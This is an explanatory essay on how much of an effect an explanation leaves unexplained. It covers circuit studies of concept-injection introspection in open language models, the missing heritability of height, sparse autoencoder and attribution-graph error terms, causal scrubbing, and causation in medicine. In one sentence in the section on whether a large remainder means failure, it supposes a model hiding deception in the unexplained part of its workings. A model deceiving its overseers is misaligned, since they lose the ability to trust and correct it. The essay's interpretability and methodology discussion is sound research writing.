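Macar and colleagues then looked for the parts of Gemma that carry the signal, and one MLP, in layer 45 of 62, stood out. When they replaced its output with the average from trials without a vector, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. When they copied its output from a trial with a vector into a trial without one, false reports increased. Copying the output of any other single MLP or attention layer did not increase them significantly.

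To look inside the MLPs they used transcoders, separately trained stand-ins that break an MLP's work into many small features, most of them inactive at any moment. They propose a mechanism in two stages:

1. Just after the layer where the vector enters, features called evidence carriers become more active as the vector gets stronger. Different vectors activate different carriers.
2. The carriers turn down gate features in later layers. The gates promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no vector. When they are weak enough, "No" stops being the default and the model can say yes.

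Macar and colleagues tested whether the gates were necessary and sufficient for the effect. When they injected a vector but set the leading gates back to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, so these gates are necessary for 74% of the effect. When they injected no vector and instead set the gates to the values they have after an injection, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time, which is 64% of the original 39.5%, measured from a baseline of zero. The gates are therefore enough to produce the effect, but not at its full size.

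The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Removing them all roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as the proposal predicts. But there are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the leading ones reduced detection only slightly, so no small group is necessary or sufficient. Transcoders are also only approximations, so their features may not exactly match the model's working parts.

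The circuit does not fully explain why some concepts are easier to detect than others. Macar and colleagues could predict 62.4% of the variation in detection rates between concepts from the activity of 4,500 features in the layers after the injection. The concept vectors alone predicted 44.4%, and position along d predicted 30.9%. About 38% of the variation remains unexplained, though some of it may be noise because each rate comes from a limited number of trials. This 38% concerns differences between concepts, whereas the 36% that was missing when they copied the gates' values concerns the average detection rate.

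The usual detection rate also understates what Gemma can do. The team trained a single vector, added to one MLP's output on every trial, to make correct reports more likely. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, still with no false claims. The same layers mattered as before, so the vector mainly amplified processing the model already did. The original rate therefore depended partly on how readily the model said yes, not only on whether it had registered the injection.

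### A second team's mechanism

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues studied the question without transcoders or a grading model. They marked ten positions in a text, injected a vector at one or none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first thing it would output, so it had no earlier words of its own to reason from.

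Three models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families picked the right position out of ten 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, averaged over several ways of labelling the positions. Guessing would give 10%. Random vectors of the same size did worse than guessing, so they do not explain the result. Accuracy was also low when the concept word was written into the text and nothing was injected, which is further evidence that odd text alone does not produce the effect. But Zou and colleagues had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and false reports were common in some versions. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly said "none" only 13% of the time.

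Two groups of attention heads affected the model's report. In the middle layers, patching a set of 32 "gate heads" could make a model report a position when no vector had been injected, or say "none" when one had. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" helped choose which position the model reported. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually reported the router heads' position. Returning the gate heads' outputs to normal could suppress the report even while the router heads still carried the position.

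This supports the idea that one part of the network controls whether the model reports a change and another supplies the details, but it does not confirm each part of Macar and colleagues' circuit. In Gemma3-27B, removing any one attention layer had barely affected detection, and no single head seemed to matter, whereas Zou and colleagues' gates are attention heads. Both results could be right, since the task and the models were different. Heads in several layers might also compensate for one another, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit, so that only changing many together has much effect. Zou and colleagues also used an automatic search to pick the heads whose patching worked best. They checked those heads on new concepts, but such a search can favour a route that the model seldom uses.

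### What could be settled in which order

Establishing the effect first told researchers what a mechanism had to explain. In Gemma, it had to explain the gap between 39% and zero, which was absent in the base model. A researcher who started by looking for whatever makes a model claim to detect a thought could have spent months explaining the base model's tendency to say yes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researcher would have explained a push towards answering yes to every question.

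Behavioural tests were enough to show that the general push did not explain Claude's reports, and that odd words in a prompt did not produce them. These tests could not show whether the injection led to a yes by promoting "yes" or by weakening "No". Macar and colleagues found that removing the 200 features that most promoted "yes" made almost no difference, while restoring the gates removed most of the effect. Mechanistic work also gave the best evidence that detection and naming are largely separate. When the team began Gemma's answer for it, so that it only had to name the concept, restoring the gates reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

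A subtler version of the yes-bias explanation is still possible. If the gates promote "No" in answer to many kinds of question, a vector that weakens them could produce false answers wherever the model has little other evidence. That might be why Qwen sometimes said it could feel its hands. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma about hands and cows while recording the same gates. Probability matching is also still possible. The carriers respond soon after the vector enters, which suggests they respond to it directly, but by that layer the activations already contain information about the text, so the network could be comparing the vector with the text.

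Neither circuit comes from Claude, where Lindsey found the effect. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so other laboratories cannot check whether Claude works the same way. Even a complete circuit would not settle whether to call the ability introspection, because researchers could agree on every step of the mechanism and still disagree about that. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Singh and others, who found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. Singh and others think the models are only detecting anomalies in general. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is a form of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and does not simply translate it into words.

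## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

Macar and colleagues knew that the gates restored only 64% of Gemma's detection rate because they had measured the full rate before they proposed a circuit. The other 36% is an unexplained remainder, the part of an established effect that a proposed cause or mechanism does not account for. Researchers find a remainder by measuring the whole effect independently of the explanation, then subtracting what the explanation produces. If they only test whether the explanation works, they may not notice what it leaves out.

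### The missing heritability of height

The best-known remainder in recent biology concerns human height. The heritability of height is the share of the variance in a population that comes from genetic differences between its members. A heritability of 80% means that the variance in height would fall by 80% if those genetic differences disappeared and nothing else changed, not that genes supply 80% of anyone's height.

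Researchers can estimate heritability without knowing any of the genes involved. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that differs between people. Let h² be the heritability and c the contribution of a shared upbringing. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike, and genetic effects simply add up, the correlations in height should be:

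- identical twins: r₁ = h² + c
- fraternal twins: r₂ = h²/2 + c

Twin studies can estimate heritability as h² = 2(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. If these correlations were 0.90 and 0.50, heritability would be 80%, shared upbringing would account for 10% of the variation in the trait, and everything else would account for the remaining 10%.

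Real twin studies also put the heritability of height at around 80%, according to the review *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. In the 2000s geneticists began using genome-wide association studies to look for the DNA responsible. These studies test hundreds of thousands of SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, to see which ones are associated with height. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) reports that studies of tens of thousands of people had linked at least 40 locations to height. Together these accounted for about 5% of the variation, or roughly a sixteenth of the heritability.

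Geneticists could see that their 40 well-supported discoveries explained very little of the total genetic effect because twin studies had already estimated its size. Without that estimate, the discoveries would have looked like a great success. Manolio and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap. There might be many more variants with smaller effects, or rare variants that the tests did not cover. Genes might also interact in ways that the studies could not detect. Or the twin studies' estimate might be too high, in which case no list of variants could account for all of it.

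Comparing siblings gave some evidence that the total was about right. Full siblings share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people, but in one large study the proportion ranged from 37% to 62%. If genes affect height, siblings who happen to share more DNA should be closer in height. The comparison gave a heritability estimate of 80% without assuming anything about how alike twins' upbringings are.

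### Where most of the missing heritability was

A study that tests hundreds of thousands of SNPs needs a very strict significance threshold, so it will miss most small effects. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height* (Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, 2010) therefore estimated how much all the SNPs together contributed to differences in height, without trying to identify which ones mattered. It compared 3,925 people, none of them closely related, at 294,831 SNPs.

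Even unrelated people differ slightly in how alike their DNA is. Let A be the genetic similarity of two people, measured so that the average pair scores about zero. If V is the total variance in height and G is the part due to the SNPs, then

expected squared difference in height = 2V − 2G·A.

The more similar the pair, the smaller the expected difference. Yang and colleagues standardised the heights, plotted the squared difference for every pair against A, and fitted a line with an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. This gives a V of 0.99 and a G of about 0.51, so the SNPs accounted for about 51% of the variance. Their more precise main method gave 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

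Individually identified SNPs accounted for only 5% at the time, so about 40 percentage points came from SNPs that researchers had measured but could not yet identify individually. Yang and colleagues suggested that much of the rest was due to variants that the measured SNPs tracked poorly, probably because those variants were rarer.

If they were right, larger studies should keep finding SNPs until the SNPs together account for about 45% of the variation in height, and then find no more. That is roughly what Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) found in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*. Using data from more than 5 million people, they identified 12,111 SNPs that together account for 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry.

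Researchers have to read whole genomes to count rarer variants as well. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so for 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and included about 40 million variants.

| What the estimate counts | Share of the variation in height |
|---|---|
| About 40 identified locations (2009) | 5% |
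| 180 identified locations (2010) | 10% |
| All measured common SNPs, identified or not (2010) | 45% |
| 12,111 identified SNPs (2022) | 40% |
| About 40 million variants from whole genomes (2026) | 71% |
| All additive genetic effects, estimated from relatives in the same database (2026) | 88% |

The 2026 study therefore recovers 80% of the heritability of height and leaves 17 percentage points unexplained. The standard errors are about 1 point or less, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. These figures do not show how the variants affect growth. A SNP can account for variation statistically even when nobody knows what it does, or when it only lies close to the variant that affects height.

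### What may fill the rest

Wainschtein and colleagues suggest several sources for the heritability still missing across the traits they studied. They left out variants that occur less than once in 10,000 copies of the genome, and their technique detects long rearrangements of DNA poorly. The reference genome they used also lacks about 8% of human DNA. But adding the rarest variants changed their estimates by only about 6% on average, and they warn that their method may be unreliable for such variants. The DNA absent from the reference genome seems to add less than 5% to the heritability due to common variants.

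The total could also be too high, since relatives share surroundings as well as genes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a geneticist's blog post, argues that an inflated total explains most of the gap for the average trait. Twin studies usually give heritabilities of 50–60%, but two methods that rely on chance genetic differences within families average about 30%, close to the 28% that Wainschtein and colleagues found from whole genomes. The post concludes that twin estimates are roughly twice the true figure.

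This is a serious objection to twin estimates in general, especially for education and intelligence, where correcting for birthplace lowered the genome estimates considerably. It is weaker for height, because the same correction barely changed the estimate and the older sibling comparison gave 80% without relying on twins. The averages in the post also come from different sets of traits in different populations. According to another blog post, *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides agree that the whole-genome study settles the debate, but each claims to have won.

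Overestimating the recovered share can also make the gap seem closed when it isn't. Tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which distorts some methods of estimating heritability. Using one such method on whole genomes, Wainschtein and colleagues first estimated the heritability of height at 86%. This was almost exactly the total estimated from relatives, so nothing would have seemed to be missing. After correcting for people's choice of partners, they estimated 70%.

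### A weak baseline

Geneticists could compare their discoveries with a fixed total. In other fields, researchers often choose the scale themselves, and their choice can make the unexplained remainder look much smaller.

Suppose a team believes it knows what one part of a language model does. To test this, it replaces that part with a simple program that follows the team's explanation. It then measures the model's loss, which is the average of −ln p over many pieces of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The full model's loss is 3.0, and with the program substituted it is 3.35.

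To calculate the share recovered, the team also needs a baseline, such as the loss when it ablates the part. Zero ablation might give a loss of 10.0, about as bad as guessing uniformly at random among 22,000 tokens, while mean ablation might give a loss of 5.0.

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Share recovered | Loss still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | (10.0 − 3.35)/(10.0 − 3.0) | 95% | 0.35 |
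| 5.0 | (5.0 − 3.35)/(5.0 − 3.0) | 82.5% | 0.35 |

The explanation is equally good in both rows, because a 0.35 increase in loss lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 30%, whichever baseline the team uses. But the work looks nearly complete in the first row and more than a sixth unfinished in the second.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 written debate between researchers, one participant points out that if the baseline is a badly damaged model, GPT-2 Small already gets most of the way to GPT-4's loss. Much of the improvement comes from simple knowledge, such as which words are common and which tend to follow each other. An explanation could therefore recover most of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 cannot. A better baseline for explaining GPT-4's special abilities would be a model that already has the simple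 ones.

### Averages that cancel

An explanation can recover 100% of an effect on average while being wrong in every case. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in everyone, and researchers think it works by blocking an enzyme. They block the enzyme without giving the drug, and blood pressure falls by 15 points in half the patients and by 5 in the other half. The explanation recovers 150% of the effect in the first half and 50% in the second, which averages to 100%.

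The team can avoid this by averaging the size of each patient's error. Each patient's result is 5 points away from the drug's 10-point effect, so the average error is 50% of the effect. The indirect-object circuit's good average similarly hid sentences on which it did far too well or far too badly.

The heritability studies have large spreads too. Wainschtein and colleagues found that whole genomes accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability of 34 traits, but the figure was 34% for the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, and 129% for the level of a liver enzyme. The 129% is very uncertain and may well be noise, but the 34% means that two thirds of the heritability of telomere length is still unaccounted for. Similarly, Yengo and colleagues found that the 12,111 SNPs that account for 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry account for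 only about 10–20% in other groups. Applying the 40% figure to everyone would therefore understate how much of the variation is unexplained in those groups.

### A name in place of an explanation

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they applaud. His answer fits every case in which opium works, with nothing left over, because the name stands for whatever produces the effect. Doctors who called lemon juice "antiscorbutic" were likewise saying only that it prevented scurvy.

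The candidate's answer has some content, because it implies that the cause is in the opium and not in the warm bed, which an experiment could test. But that is a claim about what is sufficient, and the examiners had asked for a mechanism.

Interpretability researchers who name a component after the inputs that activate it can miss part of what it does. Participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discuss a "French neuron", a unit in a language model that responds to French text. The model has several, and some matter much more than others, so they probably don't all do the same thing. One participant suspects that much of a neuron's usefulness lies in what the label leaves out. To check, a researcher could use the label to predict the neuron's value on each input, then subtract the prediction from the real value. If the model performs worse without the remainder, "French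 neuron" describes when the neuron is active but not what it contributes.

### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as a combination of a few learned directions, make part of the remainder explicit. Researchers use them because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They call the directions features, and for a layer's activations h the calculation is:

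f = ReLU(Wh + b)
ĥ = Vf + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, f records how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep ĥ close to the original h while keeping most entries in f at zero. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is whatever the features fail to capture, and researchers can calculate it exactly for every input.

Researchers can always reduce the error by allowing more features to be active. But if they allow as many as there are numbers in h, the list of features can copy the activations perfectly without explaining them. A small error is therefore impressive only if few features are active.

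A small error in the activations can still greatly change what the model does. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing activations with their reconstructions changed a model's predictions considerably more than adding random errors of the same size. Researchers therefore also run the model on the reconstructions and measure its loss. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This comparison is easier to interpret than a percentage of the loss because it does not depend on how badly a damaged model performs.

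A good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but found only 9% of the features, so the missing 29% of the variation greatly understated how much they had got wrong. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart, but nobody knows their true features.

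### Error terms in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs use similar features to trace how a model arrives at a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders, which Macar and colleagues later used on Gemma, and drew a graph showing how features influence one another and, ultimately, the output.

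The transcoders are imperfect, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's at every layer and position, and add it back as an error term. These error terms guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

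In the graph, each error term appears as a node that influences later features but has no inputs, so readers can see how much of the output depends on unexplained parts of the calculation. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each head takes information from. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head took information from that word.

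Without the error terms, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its authors tried. The two figures measure different things, and the second depends on what the authors found satisfying. The published examples come mostly from the successes, so a reader who saw only those would think the method explains much more than it does.

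### Causal scrubbing

Without building a replacement, researchers can also test how much of a behaviour an explanation preserves. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the idea that an explanation implies which changes should not affect the behaviour. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activations on an input of 5 should be interchangeable with those on an input of 8.

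The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of simple calculations, and state which component of the network performs each one.
2. For each component in the diagram, replace its activations with those from a random input that gives the same result for that calculation. Do the same for everything that feeds into it.
3. Replace whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from any random input.
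4. Measure how well the network still performs.

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small network that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced: (()) passes and )( fails. The researchers thought that three attention heads supplied the answer. Two checked that the sequence started with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. When the researchers scrubbed everything except what this account required, the network kept 93% of its performance. The figure fell to 88% when they added claims about how the first two heads made their checks, to 84% when they instead added claims about the third head, and to 72% when they added all the claims together.

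More detailed explanations score lower because they allow more replacements, each of which can expose a mistake. An explanation that claimed only that the whole network matters would allow no real changes and would score 100%, just as a dormitive virtue accounts for every case of sleep. The 72% score is therefore more informative than the 93% score.

The scale also gives high scores to poor predictions. It sets 100% at the network's normal loss of 0.0003 and 0% at its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A network with such a low loss almost always gives the correct answer a probability near 1, so when shuffling makes an answer wrong, the loss on it is about 8 or more. If half the sequences are balanced, shuffling makes about half the answers wrong, and the average loss is at least 4. Giving each answer a 50% probability produces a loss of only 0.69, which would score about 83%. The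 scrubbed network might still judge most sequences correctly, because a few confident mistakes can raise the loss a great deal, but a score of 72% doesn't mean that the explanation covers nearly three quarters of what the network has learned about brackets.

The test was most useful when an explanation scored badly. Researchers had described "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Mary Smith" appears in a text, a later "Mary" suggests "Smith". In a small language model, Redwood Research found that the simplest version of this account preserved only 35% of the performance on text where induction was likely to help. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one, and added some routes that the first version had left out, which raised the figure to 86%. They had learned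 from the low score that the familiar explanation was incomplete, and could use the same test to check each repair.

Causal scrubbing can still miss serious errors. If two properties always occur together in the test data, such as being the first name in a sentence and being its subject, the test cannot show which one a component responds to. It also cannot try a replacement unless the data contain a suitable input. Errors can cancel out too. If an explanation leaves out one component that helps and another that interferes, removing both may barely change the score. Redwood Research suggests letting a critic add detail to the explanation wherever it would change the result most, which would expose many omissions of this kind. A high score is much stronger evidence if it stays high after a critic has done this.

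### Whether a large remainder means failure

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an explanation leaves a lot out. The sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argue roughly as follows:

1. The abilities that make advanced models worth worrying about account for only a small part of their performance, measured from a weak baseline.
2. Current explanations leave out more than that.
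3. So they may leave out everything that matters for safety.

One sceptic, who calls his arithmetic rough, estimates that an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only match GPT-3.5. He thinks an explanation would need to recover about 99%. These percentages are measured from a baseline that uses little more than word frequencies. One of the best explanations of a single attention head at the time recovered 77% of what the head did, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%.

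The defender replies that an explanation can be useful without being complete. He expects the unexplained part to be mostly dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways. Some of what appears unexplained may also come from the tests, because replacing activations can put a model into a state it never normally reaches. The sceptic answers that this needs evidence, since a wrong explanation would produce the same loss of performance.

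Sceptics are right that an incomplete explanation is inadequate for some uses. A team that wants to rule out hidden deception needs to know what the explanation leaves out, because even if it covers 95%, the deception could be in the other 5%. But a team that wants to show that a certain component affects how often a model refuses requests doesn't need a complete explanation. That claim can be true and useful even if the component accounts for only a third of the effect.

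The size of the remainder does not settle whether the approach can be completed. In 2009 the identified variants accounted for a sixteenth of the heritability of height, which looked at least as bad as anything in interpretability. Yang and colleagues showed that the approach was sound by studying the remainder. They found that most of it consisted of more variants of the kind geneticists had already been finding, and estimated how much of the heritability larger studies would explain.

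Interpretability researchers have only begun this kind of analysis. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error from the activations, and that larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. The rest of the error seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. This suggests that adding features will not remove all of the error, although a different method might.

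In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that they have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods they can judge by their usefulness on particular problems. Leo Gao defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A team that takes the pragmatic approach still has to measure what its explanations leave out, because a method that works on one problem may rely on something absent from the next.

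### What to report

A reader can judge what an explanation leaves out only if the researchers give five things. The 2026 results for height include all of them:

| What to state | Why it matters | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, and how they measured it | an error here changes the remainder | 88% of the variation, estimated from relatives |
| Baseline | a weak one makes any explanation look good | no contribution from genetic differences |
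| Share recovered | shows how much the explanation produces | 71 of the 88 points, or 80% |
| Spread across cases | an average can hide errors that cancel | European ancestry only; results for other groups may differ |
| Remainder, in the original units | does not shrink when someone changes the baseline | 17 points, with several possible sources |

Researchers should choose the total and the baseline before they test the explanation. Someone who already knows the loss is 3.35 can easily think of reasons why 10.0 is the proper baseline.

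## Judging that something is a cause when its mechanism is unknown

Geneticists know that genes affect height, although they cannot say how most of the 12,111 SNPs do it. That gap harms nobody, but much more is at stake in medicine, where doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works, or that an exposure kills, but little idea how. Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether anyone can establish such a claim before finding the mechanism. If nobody can, patients may have to wait decades for a treatment that already works.

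### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim needs support of two kinds. According to Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, anyone who wants to establish a causal claim in medicine normally has to establish both:

1. that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated, and
2. that some mechanism explains instances of the effect in terms of the cause and can account for the correlation.

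"Appropriately correlated" means that A and B remain correlated after researchers allow for potential confounders, which are other factors linked to both. If A is smoking, B is lung cancer and C stands for confounders such as age, then the probability of B given A and C must differ from the probability of B given C without A. Researchers "establish" a claim when they can properly use it as evidence for further claims, which requires confidence that it is true and that later findings will not overturn it. "Normally" allows for exceptions, such as when a failure to treat causes a blood clot, because an absence cannot start a mechanism.

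The second condition requires researchers to establish that a mechanism exists, but not to work out what it is. Someone who comes home to a locked house and finds the television gone knows that a burglar got in, but may never learn how. Much of the argument about the thesis comes from confusing these two kinds of knowledge.

Williamson thinks correlation is not enough to establish a cause because two things can go together for reasons that nobody thought to check. For example, coeliac disease and HIV both became more common over the same years, but neither caused the other. He also cites the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which decided in 2013 not to treat mobile phones as an established cause of cancer. The largest study had found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users, and a large Swedish study had similar results. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak,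 so IARC judged chance or bias a more likely explanation.

### The black-box view

Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, thinks that "smoking causes lung cancer" means, in part, that some mechanism connects the two. But he denies that researchers have to identify the mechanism before they are entitled to make the claim. Turks have known for centuries that adding water to the spirit raki turns it cloudy, and it would be absurd to say that they did not know this until a chemist explained it.

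He adds an argument about where the demand for mechanisms would end:

1. Suppose that nobody may call A a cause of B before identifying the mechanism between them.
2. That mechanism consists of smaller causes and effects, so each of those needs a mechanism too.
3. Either this goes on for ever, or it ends at a causal link with no mechanism that anyone can find.
4. In both cases, nobody would ever be entitled to call anything a cause.

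The argument works against anyone who wants every mechanism identified, but not against a biologist who stops at molecules and chemical bonds because other evidence already supports the links at that level.

Howick (2011) argues in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that well-controlled comparisons of treated and untreated patients were enough to show that some treatments worked, even though doctors did not fully understand how. Doctors used aspirin for decades before Vane's work on prostaglandins explained its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand general anaesthesia. They also treat the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with implanted electrodes, without being sure how this works.

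Williamson replies that these cases fit his thesis, because a comparison can show that a mechanism exists. If many good trials agree, the effect is large, and researchers have ruled out chance, bias, confounding and other non-causal explanations, then either A causes B or B causes A. If A came first, A is the cause. Either way there must be a mechanism, although the trials do not reveal what it is. He thinks the evidence is rarely this good, so most causal claims also need support from laboratory work or established theory.

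Howick objects that this reasoning is circular. If the only evidence for a mechanism is that the treatment made a difference in a trial, the second condition adds nothing to what the trial already showed. He is right when trials are conclusive. The condition matters more when they are not, as with mobile phones, or when there is good reason to think that no mechanism could exist.

An intermediate position is that a causal claim needs at least one kind of evidence, but not always both. Howick comes close to this view. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so anyone who understands breathing can infer that it will help, and Howick doubts that the trial which later confirmed this was necessary. But doctors already knew from earlier comparisons that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe.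 They used the mechanism only to infer that shrinking a goitre would ease breathing. Fiorentino and Dammann take another intermediate position in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, where they say that the two kinds of evidence together are often sufficient for a causal claim, but that neither philosophers nor doctors should treat both as necessary.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Both sides cite the same episode from the 1840s, when childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth, was killing women in the Vienna General Hospital. The hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students staffed the first, and they also dissected corpses. Midwives staffed the second and did no dissections. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reports 2,117 deaths from the fever among 18,793 women in the first clinic from July 1840 to October 1846, or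 11.3%. In the second clinic the rate stayed around 3 to 4%, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*.

An official commission blamed foreigners, poor ventilation and dirty linen. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, was not satisfied and looked for differences between the clinics. The midwives had women lie on their sides to give birth, so he tried that, and the death rate did not change. He noticed that women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital fell ill less often than those who gave birth inside it. Then in 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after cutting a finger during an autopsy, and the damage to his body resembled what Semmelweis had seen in the women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" from corpses to patients. By June 1847 he was making them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

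| Deaths from childbed fever | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| 1847, with washing from about June | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 1848, with washing all year | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The first clinic's death rate fell by 10.1 percentage points between 1846 and 1848. Washing may not account for the whole fall, because the second clinic's rate also fell, by 1.5 points. Subtracting that leaves 8.6 points, or about 86 fewer deaths per thousand women. The first clinic's rate had also dropped to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, before the washing began. But it rose again to about 18% in April, so whatever caused the earlier drop did not last.

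The hospital's older records support Semmelweis. In a typical year before 1823, fewer than 1% of the women died of the fever. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (2007) links the later rise to the introduction of pathological anatomy in 1823, which brought regular autopsies. All this makes a strong case that something on the doctors' hands was killing patients.

Semmelweis was less successful in explaining how the washing worked. He came to believe that any decaying animal matter, from a corpse or a living patient, could enter a woman's blood and make it decompose. The actual cause is bacteria. Broadbent argues that our reasons for accepting that the washing worked cannot include a mechanism that we now reject. That excludes the decomposing blood, but Semmelweis was right that hands carried something harmful and that chlorine made it harmless. He also tested his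 idea on animals. So he had identified the first steps of a mechanism, but not the infection that followed.

Russo and Williamson note that doctors did not accept Semmelweis's claim until germ theory supplied the mechanism, and they take this to support their thesis. Broadbent answers that if doctors were right to wait, then we would still be right to dismiss hand-washing if nobody had discovered germs, however many lives it had saved. Williamson can now reply that the results might themselves have established that some mechanism existed, but in that case the doctors had much less reason to wait.

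It is not clear that doctors resisted Semmelweis's theory mainly because it lacked a mechanism. In *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine*, Gillies argues that the theory conflicted with the framework doctors then used to classify diseases. Others put more of the blame on Semmelweis. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* points out that the first results, published in late 1847, covered only seven months, and that mortality had risen in three of them. The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* adds that he waited thirteen years to publish his full treatise and filled parts of it with attacks on his critics. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, Tulodziecki goes further and denies that he was the excellent reasoner whom philosophers admire, which would make his rejection unsurprising.

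Some readers accepted Semmelweis's evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice from 1852, calls the evidence overwhelming but takes it to prove that doctors carry the disease from one patient to another, which leaves out the role of matter from corpses. Semmelweis had claimed both that chlorine washing saved lives and that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. His evidence for the first claim was much stronger, and a doctor who thought the second absurd still had good reason to wash his hands.

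### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 similar hospital patients who did not. Of the men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. They then asked some 40,000 British doctors about their smoking and recorded who died of what. In 1956 they reported these rates for men over 35:

| Smoking | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 men per year |
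|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Light | 0.47 |
| Moderate | 0.86 |
| Heavy | 1.66 |

The heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of the non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might still be harmless, because a gene could make people both fond of tobacco and prone to cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such a gene would have to do. Suppose that it multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r, that a proportion p₁ of smokers carry it, and that a smaller proportion p₀ of non-smokers do. If smoking does nothing, then

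smokers' rate / non-smokers' rate = (1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed either p₁/p₀ or r. To explain a ratio of 24, the gene would therefore have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and would have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least 24. Even if every heavy smoker carried it, no more than about 4% of non-smokers could. Nobody knew of any such gene. We can make this argument without knowing what smoke does to a lung, but only because the effect is so large. If smoking had raised the risk by 30%, an unnoticed gene could easily have explained the increase.

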